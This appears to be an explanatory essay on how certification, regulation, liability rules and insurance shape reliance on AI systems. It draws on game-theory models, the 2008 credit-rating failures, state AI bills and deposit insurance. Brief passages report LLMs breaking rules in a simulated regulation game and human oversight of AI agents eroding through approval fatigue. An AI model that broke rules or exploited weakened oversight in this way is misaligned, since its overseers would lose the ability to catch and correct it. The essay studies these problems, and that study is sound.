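The penalty in the model is an average across unsafe uses, so a fine of 40 on one unsafe use in ten counts as 4. Developers in the model pay it even if no user checks, but real regulators may learn about unsafe systems mainly from complaints. If so, the average penalty would fall as users checked less, and a fine that was once large enough might become too small.

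Raising the penalty can backfire if it stays below 3. Suppose 70% of users never check and the penalty is 1, so developers build safe systems. A new law then raises the penalty to 2.5. Unsafe development now earns 7.5 from users who never check and 0.75 from those who do, so it pays only if more than about 93% of users never check. But if publicity about the law persuades 95% of users that they needn't check, an unsafe developer earns about 7.2 on average, while a safe one still earns 7. Developers therefore switch to unsafe systems, even though the law made it less profitable to sell one to any given user.

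In the long run, the model can settle into three simple outcomes:

| Users | Developers | When the outcome is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Never use AI | Unsafe | Unsafe AI does users more harm than good |
| Use AI and never check | Unsafe | Unsafe AI is still better for users than no AI, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Use AI and never check | Safe | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

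Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI needs both meaningful penalties and users who are able to check at least occasionally. Their condition for the stable safe outcome is weaker, because in that outcome nobody checks and the penalty alone keeps developers acting safely. Checking matters more before that outcome is reached, or where penalties are too low.

A large penalty doesn't guarantee the good outcome either. Developers pay for safety whether or not anyone uses their system, but they pay the penalty only when someone does. With a penalty of 4 and no users who check, a safe developer earns 10x − 3 and an unsafe one earns 6x, where x is now the share of people who use AI at all. The safe developer earns more only if that share is above 75%. When most people have stopped using AI, developers have little reason to make it safe, so too little reliance can also keep AI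 unsafe.

### Regulators with a reputation to lose

The penalty in that model is a fixed number, which assumes that regulators always enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) lets regulators choose whether to enforce them. In one version, regulators receive funding of 4 when people use AI, and enforcement costs them 0.5. If people use AI regardless of what regulators do, a regulator that enforces the rules keeps at most 3.5 and one that does nothing keeps 4. Regulators therefore do nothing, however severe the penalties are on paper, and developers ignore the rules.

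One remedy is to reward regulators for every unsafe developer they catch. In the simulations, this often led to another cycle. Once most developers were safe, regulators had few unsafe developers left to catch, so they stopped enforcing the rules and unsafe developers returned.

Results were better when people used AI only if the regulator had a good record. A lenient regulator then gets 0 instead of 4, while one that enforces the rules can still get 3.5. When developers are safe, the regulator does better by enforcing the rules as long as more than an eighth of people (0.5/4) base their decision on its record, even if everyone else trusts AI blindly. Alalawi and colleagues did not model this mix of users.

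This remedy fails if enforcement is too expensive. If it costs 5, regulators spend more on it than the 4 they receive, so few enforce the rules without a large reward. People who insist on a good record then don't use AI. If even unsafe AI would do them more good than harm, their caution leaves them worse off. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for the most advanced systems, because testing them takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power. They suggest that governments pay to build up this capacity.

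Following a regulator's record is less work than checking every product, but it helps only if the record is accurate. One of the two models assumes that a check always reveals whether the system is safe, and the other assumes that everyone knows whether the regulator enforces the rules. Real users have less information, as with TRUSTe's seal or the US government's review of new AI models.

In both models, people also meet at random and choose from a short list of strategies, and users can't choose between competing products. Alalawi and colleagues assume that regulators lose money when people avoid AI. That fits a private certifier better than a government agency with a fixed budget, because a certifier's seal is hard to sell if nobody trusts it.

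Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play all three parts in Alalawi and colleagues' game. Making trust depend on the regulator's reputation sometimes led developers and regulators to break the rules more often and users to refuse to trust them. The two models also behaved differently from each other. Their choices from a list of payoffs are weak evidence about people, but the experiment shows that whether the remedy works depends on how the players reason.

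### A weak rule for the last firm in the chain

Companies can also leave safety work to one another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, models a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and a firm that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The maker acts first. Each can improve the product's performance and safety, and they share the revenue.

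In a simple case, each unit of safety adds one unit of revenue, which the two parties split equally. Each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units, because beyond that point the extra cost would exceed its half of the extra revenue. The final product has a safety level of 0.5.

Suppose a regulator requires the adapting firm to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds that level, but the maker can now stop working on safety because it knows the adapting firm must reach 0.4 regardless. The maker's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves about 0.06 in costs and comes out slightly ahead. The adapting firm does all the safety work, goes no further than the rule requires, and loses most of its profit from safety.

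| Minimum safety level | Safety the maker adds | Final safety | Maker's profit from safety | Adapting firm's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the adapting firm | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the maker, 1 for the adapting firm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the adapting firm makes the product less safe. With a lower minimum, the maker would lose more revenue than it saved. A minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer, unless it is so high that a firm abandons the product.

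The result therefore depends on the rule being weak, meaning it requires no more safety than the market already provides. The rule must also bind the adapting firm, since a minimum for the maker alone does not backfire. Finally, both companies must have been willing to invest in safety and performance without any rule. This condition fails if improving either safety or performance makes the other much more expensive, or if the market would have provided no safety without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires whenever these conditions hold and costs rise with the square of the improvement. In their simulations, weak rules also backfired when the companies could bargain over how to split the revenue.

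The last row of the table shows how rules for both companies can help both. Without rules, each pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue from it, so both do too little. Both would gain from agreeing to do more, but the adapting firm moves last and would do better by breaking the agreement, and the maker knows this. Setting minimum safety levels for both makes the agreement binding. Safety then doubles, and each company's profit from it rises by a third.

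This failure comes from one company counting on another's legal duty, and users play no part in it. The model also assumes that safer products earn more, which requires buyers to be able to recognise them. If buyers checked only for a certificate, neither company would gain by exceeding the minimum. The results are proofs and simulations, and how often real AI companies behave this way is an open question.

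### Credit ratings before 2008

In the American mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis, many parties relied on one safeguard, credit ratings. Lenders sold home loans to banks, which bundled them into securities. Credit rating agencies graded the securities, and investors around the world bought them. The top grade, AAA, was supposed to mean that losses were extremely unlikely.

In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, concluded that banks could not have sold these securities without the agencies' "seal of approval", and that investors relied on the ratings "often blindly". Others in the chain also checked little, and many lenders took borrowers' word for their income. Large banks tested samples of the loans they bought and found that many fell short of their standards, but sold the securities anyway without telling investors. Citigroup's chief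 executive told the inquiry that a multibillion-dollar holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

Supervisors also relied on the ratings. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* quotes testimony that many regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, had assumed investors could always sell AAA securities easily.

The agencies were not good enough to carry this responsibility. The inquiry found that they used flawed computer models, came under pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, and spent too little on the work despite record profits. According to the Center for Public Integrity, they gave investment-grade ratings, which mark a security as fairly safe, to more than 2,000 mortgage securities in the first two weeks of July 2007. On 10 July, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds and Standard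 & Poor's put another $7.35 billion under review, and thousands more downgrades followed.

Suppose a bank, a rating agency and an investor each catch 60% of bad securities, and their misses are independent. Only 6.4% get past all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the bank and the investor rely on the rating instead of checking for themselves, 40% get through. The agency would have to catch about 94% to match the three separate checks.

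It is less clear that investors were fooled. In 2009 the Obama administration blamed investors for relying too much on rating agencies. A post on Econlib (2009) objected that regulators had encouraged this reliance, because American bank rules had used ratings since 1931. The inquiry also found that some investors had to use ratings and that bank capital rules depended on them. If a rule lets a bank hold less capital against AAA securities, the bank has a reason to buy them even if it doubts the grade. An AI certificate could have the same effect if insurers or public buyers had to accept it in place of their own tests.

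The inquiry's majority said that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies. Four of its members dissented from the report, according to Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. A Senate subcommittee with members from both parties also called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause" of the crisis, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. There is strong evidence that banks, investors and supervisors all left much of the checking to the agencies, though nobody can rerun the 2000s with better agencies to measure how much of the crisis this explains.

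### Human oversight as a safeguard

When a public body starts to use AI for decisions about welfare or policing, it often promises that a person will review the output. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes such review as the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The reviewer is the last person who could correct an error everyone else has missed.

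Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. For example, police officers in London accepted false matches from face recognition software. Green argues that such policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid blame for the harm that results.

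Part of the problem is that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule, as Green told the Financial Times (Ford School, 2025). The software can also mislead them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

Reviewers may also trust a system because of what they think it is. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a Dutch caseworker who uses software that applies legal rules to people's records. If a record is out of date, the decision will be wrong. But the caseworker may not look for such errors, because software that merely "implements the law" seems unable to make them.

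*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that, when public services use AI, even a good reviewer can correct only the cases they receive. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and a public body sends the 1,000 that look most doubtful to reviewers. If these include 300 of the errors and the reviewers catch half of those, 350 errors, or 70% of the total, remain. The public body can still truthfully say that people review its doubtful cases.

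Oversight in this example is still worth having, because it reduces errors by 30%. By the break-even test, it would increase total harm only if it led the public body to use the system for over 43% more decisions. Green gives good reasons to think that promises of oversight encourage adoption, but does not measure by how much.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, make oversight harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who receive so many requests for approval that they stop reading them closely. It also applies psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues say responsibility for oversight falls almost entirely on users, who lack the tools to do it well. This is a position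 paper, and some of its evidence comes from early studies and users' own accounts.

A developer may count on reviewers to catch its system's mistakes, while the reviewers assume the developer has tested it thoroughly. The organisation that bought the system may rely on both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that when an error gets through, reviewers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or organisations.

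Some reviewers catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect use computer-generated risk scores. When a technical fault made some scores wrong, staff were more likely to override the wrong scores than the accurate ones. They had other information about the families, which probably helped. Green treats this as a partial exception. The case suggests that oversight can work when reviewers have their own evidence and are free to disagree.

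It is hard to say which case is more typical. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks in controlled studies. Public bodies could learn more from their own records. An official who approves recommendations faster than anyone could read them is not checking them, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests using random audits to find such cases. Green would go further and require agencies to show evidence that their reviewers can do the job before adopting an algorithm. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

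### When it makes sense to leave checking to others

Relying on someone else's check is often sensible. If 1,000 hospitals each spent 100 hours testing the same software, they would spend 100,000 hours in total, and many would still have too few patients for a reliable result. One laboratory could run a much larger test in 5,000 hours, a twentieth of the time, and every hospital would learn more from the published results than from its own test.

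Bashir and colleagues' model also supports this defence. In the worked example, three-quarters of users could skip checking without giving developers a reason to become unsafe. The others need not check every time, since occasional checkers discourage unsafe developers just as much as constant ones do, with about half the effort. Occasional checking works this well partly because developers in the model choose once and never change. But suppose a developer offers a safe system for three rounds until users relax, then makes it unsafe. If users check one round in four from then on, the developer earns about 5.2 a round on average, compared with 7 for staying safe. Making the system unsafe would benefit the developer only in the last two of the ten rounds, when it has little future business to lose.

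People who rely on a shared check need to know that someone is doing it, and whoever does it needs a reason to do it well. The Indiana banks had a reason to check one another carefully because they guaranteed one another's debts. Rating agencies had less reason to be careful, because the firms whose securities they graded paid their fees, and investors bore most of the losses when the grades were wrong.

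A shared test also can't cover differences between sites, which is why Google's mammography system needed adjusting at the British sites. A hospital can rely on a laboratory to test how well the software reads mammograms in general, but it still has to check whether the software works with its own scanners and patients.

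## Who bears the loss when a certified AI system fails

AI certification is only partly comparable to deposit insurance, because depositors get their money back when an insured bank fails, but a certificate doesn't compensate a patient when the software misses a tumour. Insured depositors stop watching their bank because they have nothing to lose. Patients have as much to lose after certification as before, so if they rely on the software too much, it is because they think it is safer than it is. In this respect a certificate is more like a credit rating, since investors who trusted AAA ratings too much lost their own money.

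Hospitals are in a different position from patients, because they decide how carefully to check but bear only part of the harm. Suppose errors in a hospital's software cause $1 million of harm a year, and the hospital pays $300,000 of this in claims. A local check that costs $100,000 a year would halve the errors and save the hospital $150,000, so it is worth doing. The hospital might drop the check for either of two reasons:

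- It wrongly believes that certification has already halved the errors. It then expects the check to save only $75,000.
- A new law halves what it has to pay for errors in certified software. The check now really does save it only $75,000.

Publishing the true error rate would restore the check in the first case but not in the second, where the hospital knows the error rate and has no financial reason to lower it. Only the second case is moral hazard, and it arises because certification has shifted part of the loss to patients. Legal defences shift losses to patients, insurance shifts them to insurers, and public backstops can shift them to taxpayers.

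### California's attempt at a safe harbour

A safe harbour reduces liability for those who meet a stated standard. American state legislatures were experimenting with such defences for AI in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025). California's SB 813 proposed one of the most generous. Under the original bill, private organisations chosen by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury or property damage would have defeated every resulting claim except one of intentional misconduct.

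The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) pointed out that the bill would protect both the developer of a certified system and the companies that used it, even if they had been negligent. It imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The organisation that certified the software might lose its licence to certify, but the bill did not make it pay the family either.

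Worse, the bill gave companies a reason not to look for problems. If a company investigated a certified system and found a danger, someone could later use that knowledge to argue that the company had caused the harm intentionally. Companies could therefore have lost their protection by checking, whereas insured depositors simply gain nothing by watching their bank. The pedestrian had never chosen the software and so could not pressure its developer by taking their business elsewhere.

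The committee also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

One argument for the bill was that certification was voluntary, so developers needed a reason to apply. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that independent specialists could update standards faster than a government agency. If certification had made systems much safer, fewer people would have been injured. But the committee thought that buyers' trust might be enough of a reward for developers. Unlike immunity, that reward would leave injured people free to sue.

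In April 2025, McNerney, the senator who wrote the bill, agreed to a weaker protection. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless the evidence showed otherwise, and companies that used the system would get no protection. The bill stalled that year, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to change the type of legal protection in a new version. By January 2026, the California Senate Rules Committee (2026) no longer listed any liability protection among the bill's provisions, and the trade association TechNet complained that the scheme lacked clear incentives.

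The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides for independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI systems, but contains no safe harbour. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for choosing IVOs.

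### Later bills

The versions of SB 813 and two later bills differ in what a company must do to get protection and what an injured person must then prove.

| Bill | What the company needs | Who gets protection | How an injured person can still win |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, original | Certification | Developers, companies that use the system and end users | Prove intentional misconduct |
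| California SB 813, April 2025 | Certification | Developers | Produce evidence that overcomes the presumption of due care |
| Ohio HB 628 | Verification for the risk that caused the injury | Defendants in general | Prove that specified misconduct caused the injury |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Its own published safety documents | Developers of frontier models | Prove intent or recklessness, if the harm is very large |
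| California SB 813, as signed | Nothing, since audits are voluntary | Nobody automatically | Prove the case in the usual way |

Ohio's H.B. 628, introduced in December 2025, ties protection more closely to what the certificate covers than the original SB 813 did. According to Maisva's *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026), the protection applies only if the injury came from a risk that the verifier was licensed to assess and did assess. A company verified only against cyberattacks, for example, would not be protected if its software gave dangerous medical advice. This would avoid rewarding a company for safety work that nobody had checked.

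But the protection is strong within those limits. The injured person would have to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the company had, for example, acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to report a newly identified risk, and that this had caused the injury. Showing ordinary carelessness would not be enough. Evidence that made misconduct 60% likely would meet the usual standard in a civil case but not this one.

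The duty to report risks is meant to stop companies from hiding what they know, but it does less to make them look for risks, because a company that never investigates has no newly identified risk to report. The verifier could address this by making regular monitoring a condition of its approval. Maisva lists failure to meet such a condition among the grounds for defeating the protection, so the hospital in the earlier example might keep its local check if the verifier required it. Monitoring in Ohio would therefore depend heavily on the verifier, whose income might come from the companies it verifies.

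According to PPC Land, Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, developers would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model, but they would not need an outside verifier. Fortune (2026) reported that the protection would cover death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic opposed it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

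Oddly, the bill's threshold would protect a developer whose carelessness seriously injured 100 people but not one whose carelessness seriously injured 99. Developers would therefore save the least money by preventing the most damaging accidents. The bill would also reward developers for publishing documents that may show little about how safe their models are.

Other states have adopted independent verification more cautiously. Virginia ordered a study of it, and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom (2026). At the federal level, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large frontier developers hire a licensed IVO every six months, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). In October 2026 Trahan also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third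 parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A legislator can thus support both outside checks and wider liability, and a developer subject to both would still have to pay for harm from dangers the verifier missed.

### Compliance as evidence of reasonable care

Even without a safe harbour, a hospital or company can use certification to defend itself. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A hospital might answer that it bought certified software and followed the manufacturer's instructions. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the original SB 813, told the state's Senate Judiciary Committee that a company could already point to its compliance with meaningful standards, and that consumers should not lose their rights when the standards were inadequate.

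American courts have long refused to treat common practice as proof of care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios had missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the appeals court still held the tugs' owner responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a hospital that followed every certification standard might still be negligent if it ignored complaints that the software was missing tumours.

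Under this rule, the patient bears the loss if the court accepts the hospital's defence; otherwise, the hospital or its insurer pays. How much checking hospitals continue to do depends on how often the defence succeeds. In the earlier example, the hospital's local check costs $100,000 a year and halves its claims, so it saves money if claims without the check exceed $200,000 a year. Those claims started at $300,000, so the defence could defeat up to a third of them before the hospital had a financial reason to stop checking.

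The real limit may be higher, because the check can also help the hospital in court. A hospital that tested the software on its own patients has better evidence of care than one that only kept a copy of the certificate. Testing would no longer give the hospital this advantage if certification alone decided the case, which is a good reason for a rule like California's.

In US medical device law, approval gives a manufacturer a stronger defence when the review behind it was more demanding. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has full FDA premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims against a device cleared through the less demanding 510(k) route. Nearly all AI devices took that route, so their makers can still be sued and have a reason to look for faults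 after clearance. The approach is sensible, though a patient injured by a fault that the full review missed may receive no compensation.

It is too early to say how much weight courts will give to AI certificates. Judges and juries may trust a certificate too much, as other people do, and a defence that the law treats as only "relevant" could then win most cases. Hospitals that expected this would have less reason to check, even though no law had given them immunity.

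### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance also protects a company from part of its losses, but it still provides money for the people the company injures. The insurer that takes on the loss has a reason to prevent accidents and may have the expertise to do so. An injured pedestrian who loses the right to sue has neither that expertise nor access to the software.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the answer, but also gives conditions under which insurance fails.

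The potential benefit is greatest where companies were taking too little care before they had insurance. One reason companies take too little care is that they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose an AI developer has assets of $1 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage. A precaution that halved this chance would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year. But the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $5 million a year. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", because a court can order it to pay more than it has.

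The table shows whether the developer would gain by paying for the precaution at $3 million or $20 million a year. In the insured case, the policy covers the full $10 billion.

| | Saving to the developer | Precaution costs $3 million | Precaution costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5 million | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Insurance, same premium with or without the precaution | None | Not worth it | Not worth it |
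| Insurance, lower premium with the precaution | $50 million | Worth it | Worth it |

In the second row, insurance makes the developer less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents without checking for precautions. In the third row, the insurer checks for the precaution and lowers the premium by the $50 million it expects to save. The developer then takes more care than it would without insurance.

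Trout lists several ways insurers can achieve this, including deductibles (which leave the first part of a loss with the customer), monitoring, safety conditions and refusal to pay customers who break the policy's terms. Insurers can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. But they may underprice risks to win customers, or encourage companies to complete checklists and hide information that could help someone sue them. An insurer that accepted a certificate in place of its own inspection could end up in the second row without realising it.

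The developer in the example would not choose to buy this policy. At a price that just covered expected losses, it would cost $100 million a year, or $50 million with the precaution. Without insurance, the developer expects to lose only $10 million a year. The law would have to require the cover. Trout comes close to this conclusion, proposing a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer for a few major AI developers. Ideally the developers would own the insurer together, which would give each a stake in the others' safety, as the Indiana banks had when they guaranteed one another's debts. Under the proposal, a developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, because it would still bear its own risk.

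Trout expects less benefit from insurance against small accidents and accidents that hurt a product's own customers. Customers can leave a careless company, so companies already have some reason to be careful. A company whose chatbot often gives bad legal advice may lose users even if no insurer is involved. By contrast, the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the system that made it possible.

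### What insurers cover and exclude

Some insurers have tried to limit their exposure to AI under ordinary policies, many of which did not mention AI and so might have covered it by default. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some management and professional liability policies, which would remove coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

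Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses a tool before insuring it, so the buyer gets an outside check as well as cover. But if the policy pays only when performance falls below the assessed level, the buyer still bears the cost of errors that were expected from the start.

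An insurance exclusion gives a hospital more reason to check, because it must pay claims itself. If the exclusion applies to a small developer with few assets, injured people may have nobody who can pay them, and there is no insurer that might have demanded precautions. Trout notes that insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks for which the mandate would create a specialised insurer.

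### The nuclear liability scheme

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious reactor accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the available insurance, added $500 million of government cover, and limited total liability for an accident to the sum of the two. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the industry.

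The operator's own insurance now pays the first $500 million of claims. If this isn't enough, the operators of every large reactor in the country contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total available is around $16 billion. For the most serious accidents, operators give up many of their legal defences, so injured people need not prove negligence. If claims exceed the total, Congress must decide what further compensation to provide.

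People near a reactor therefore get more reliable compensation than they would from a single operator that might go bankrupt. Insurers still have a reason to inspect plants, and each operator has a reason to worry about the others. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an organisation to inspect plants and share lessons. Shared liability may have encouraged this, but so did the fear that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power.

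The cap leaves the largest losses uncovered. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times the amount available under the American scheme. In an accident of that size, the injured or taxpayers would bear most of the loss. Operators also save nothing by preventing damage beyond the cap.

Trout studies how insurers price catastrophes in four areas, nuclear power, cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism, and finds that insurance works best with rules that assign liability to one party or do not require proof of fault. Such rules would help people injured by AI, who might otherwise have to work out whether the fault lay with the maker of a general model, the firm that adapted it or the hospital.

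Copying the rest of the scheme would be harder. If five AI developers had to provide $16 billion between them, each would owe $3.2 billion, and a developer that had just caused a disaster might be unable to pay. Many nuclear operators served separate regions, so they could share safety information without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete directly and guard their methods. A reactor accident happens at a known place, while an AI system's errors may be spread over millions of conversations. The nuclear model therefore suits a large, identifiable disaster better than many separate errors, such as missed tumours or bad advice.

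### Would governments rescue AI companies?

Public backstops can also protect investors. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the government might provide a "backstop" to help finance the company's spending on chips and data centres. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had confused her point. On 6 November, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed.

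OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. But in an October letter to the White House, OpenAI had asked for wider tax credits for AI infrastructure and for support, including loan guarantees, for manufacturers that supply the industry. Such help would lower OpenAI's costs but would not commit the government to rescuing the company.

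Altman had also said on a podcast that the government would probably end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. Altman later explained that this referred to disasters such as a large cyberattack carried out with AI, and not to companies that built too many data centres. The distinction matters, because the two kinds of help protect different people:

- A guarantee on data-centre loans repays lenders if the company cannot. It gives them less reason to ask whether the company will earn enough, but pays nothing to a patient whom the company's system has harmed.
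- A fund like the nuclear one pays the injured. The company's shareholders can still lose everything.

A government rescue of an AI supplier can help the injured indirectly, since a company that stays in business can pay damages. It could also increase reliance on the system even if no one thinks the system is more accurate. A hospital that expects its supplier to survive has less need to keep a second system ready or to train staff to work without AI. That may be reasonable if the service would continue, but the hospital would be wrong to infer that the government had found the software safe.

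Sacks's promise does not determine what a future government would do, just as similar promises about banks did not. The promise is more believable because there are several competitors, and a failed developer's customers could move to another. It is less believable if all of them have borrowed to build data centres based on the same demand forecast, since a fall in demand could then endanger them all at once.

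Nobody seems to have measured whether lenders expect a government rescue. Researchers could adapt the interest-rate comparisons from studies of banks, but they would have to allow for profitable parent companies and investors' optimism about AI, either of which can make borrowing cheap even when lenders expect no public money. A useful test would be whether, when Sacks ruled out a bailout, borrowing costs rose more for the developers that a government was most likely to save than for similar technology companies.

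There is even less evidence about customers. The experiments with labels and certificates measured responses to claims about a system's quality, and no participant was told that the government would rescue its developer. Hospitals' contracts and emergency plans might provide better evidence. If hospitals kept fewer alternatives to the largest developers' systems than to equally reliable systems from smaller developers, one possible reason would be that they expected a rescue, though larger developers may also be less likely to fail.

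## Designing safeguards that keep reliance in line with safety

A design feature that corrects one cause of excessive reliance may do nothing about another. A hospital that pays for less than a third of the harm from its software needs an incentive to prevent the rest, which a clearer label won't provide. A hospital that has misread a certificate needs better information. A radiologist who knows the software's error rate but still has sixty images to read needs a quicker way to check them.

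### Limits and shared losses in deposit insurance

Deposit insurers have long tried to prevent runs without removing every reason for depositors to watch their banks. Their simplest tool is a limit on what each depositor gets back. IADI's *Deposit Insurance in 2026* (2026), a report by the insurers' international association, finds that the average scheme covers 96% of depositors in full but only 42% of the value of eligible deposits. A limit can protect nearly everyone who cannot judge a bank's loans, while the few large depositors still have a lot to lose.

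Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt cite an International Monetary Fund rule of thumb that deposit insurance should be limited to one to two times a country's annual output per person. The average limit was 3.2 times in 2024, down from 4.6 in 2013, mainly because economies and prices grew while many limits stayed the same. One study in their review found that banks in the European Union took less risk after their countries introduced explicit deposit insurance, which it attributed to governments being able to say credibly in a written scheme what they would not cover. However, depositors above the limit may still run, as Silicon Valley Bank's did.

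Insurers can also make every depositor bear part of the loss, for example by repaying only 90% of each account. This gives small savers a reason to monitor their bank, but few know how to, and all of them can rush to withdraw their money. Until 2007, Britain guaranteed the first £2,000 of a deposit in full and 90% of the next £33,000. In September of that year, savers queued outside Northern Rock after news that the bank needed emergency support. The partial guarantee was not the only cause of the run, but it gave people a reason to join it. Within weeks, Britain was guaranteeing the first £35,000 in full.

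It makes more sense to share losses with people who can reduce the risk, such as a bank's owners. Capital requirements do this by putting more of the owners' money at stake. The evidence for them is weaker than the theory suggests. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt cite one study in which strict capital rules only slightly reduced the harm from generous insurance. In another study they cite, rules that tied capital to risk did not stop large American banks from shifting risk onto the public.

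### Premiums and supervision

An insurer can charge risky banks more. In the earlier example of an insured bank, the owners expected 5 from a safe plan and 12.5 from a gamble that cost the insurer 12.5 on average. With a flat premium of 2, the owners still expect more from the gamble (10.5) than from the safe plan (3). If the insurer charges nothing for the safe plan and 12.5 for the gamble, they expect 5 from the safe plan and nothing from the gamble.

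IADI reports that 62% of deposit insurers varied their premiums by risk in 2024, up from 43% in 2013. The Inquirer's *Insured deposits up 41% as coverage doubled* reports that the Philippines still charges banks a flat 0.2% of deposits a year, though its insurer has asked the World Bank to study a change. Pricing by risk requires detailed information about each bank. Only 32% of insurers that mainly collect premiums and repay depositors do it, compared with 84% of those with the broadest powers. Some countries also worry that premiums would rise in a recession, when banks can least afford them.

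Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt conclude that risk-based premiums restrain banks better than flat ones, but they list several weaknesses. Insurers measure past and present risks better than future ones, so a bank can take on new risks once it knows its premium. Premiums in poorer countries are often too low because banks could not pay the full price. A premium based on each bank's own risk also leaves out the extra cost of many banks failing together, so it can encourage banks to take the same risks.

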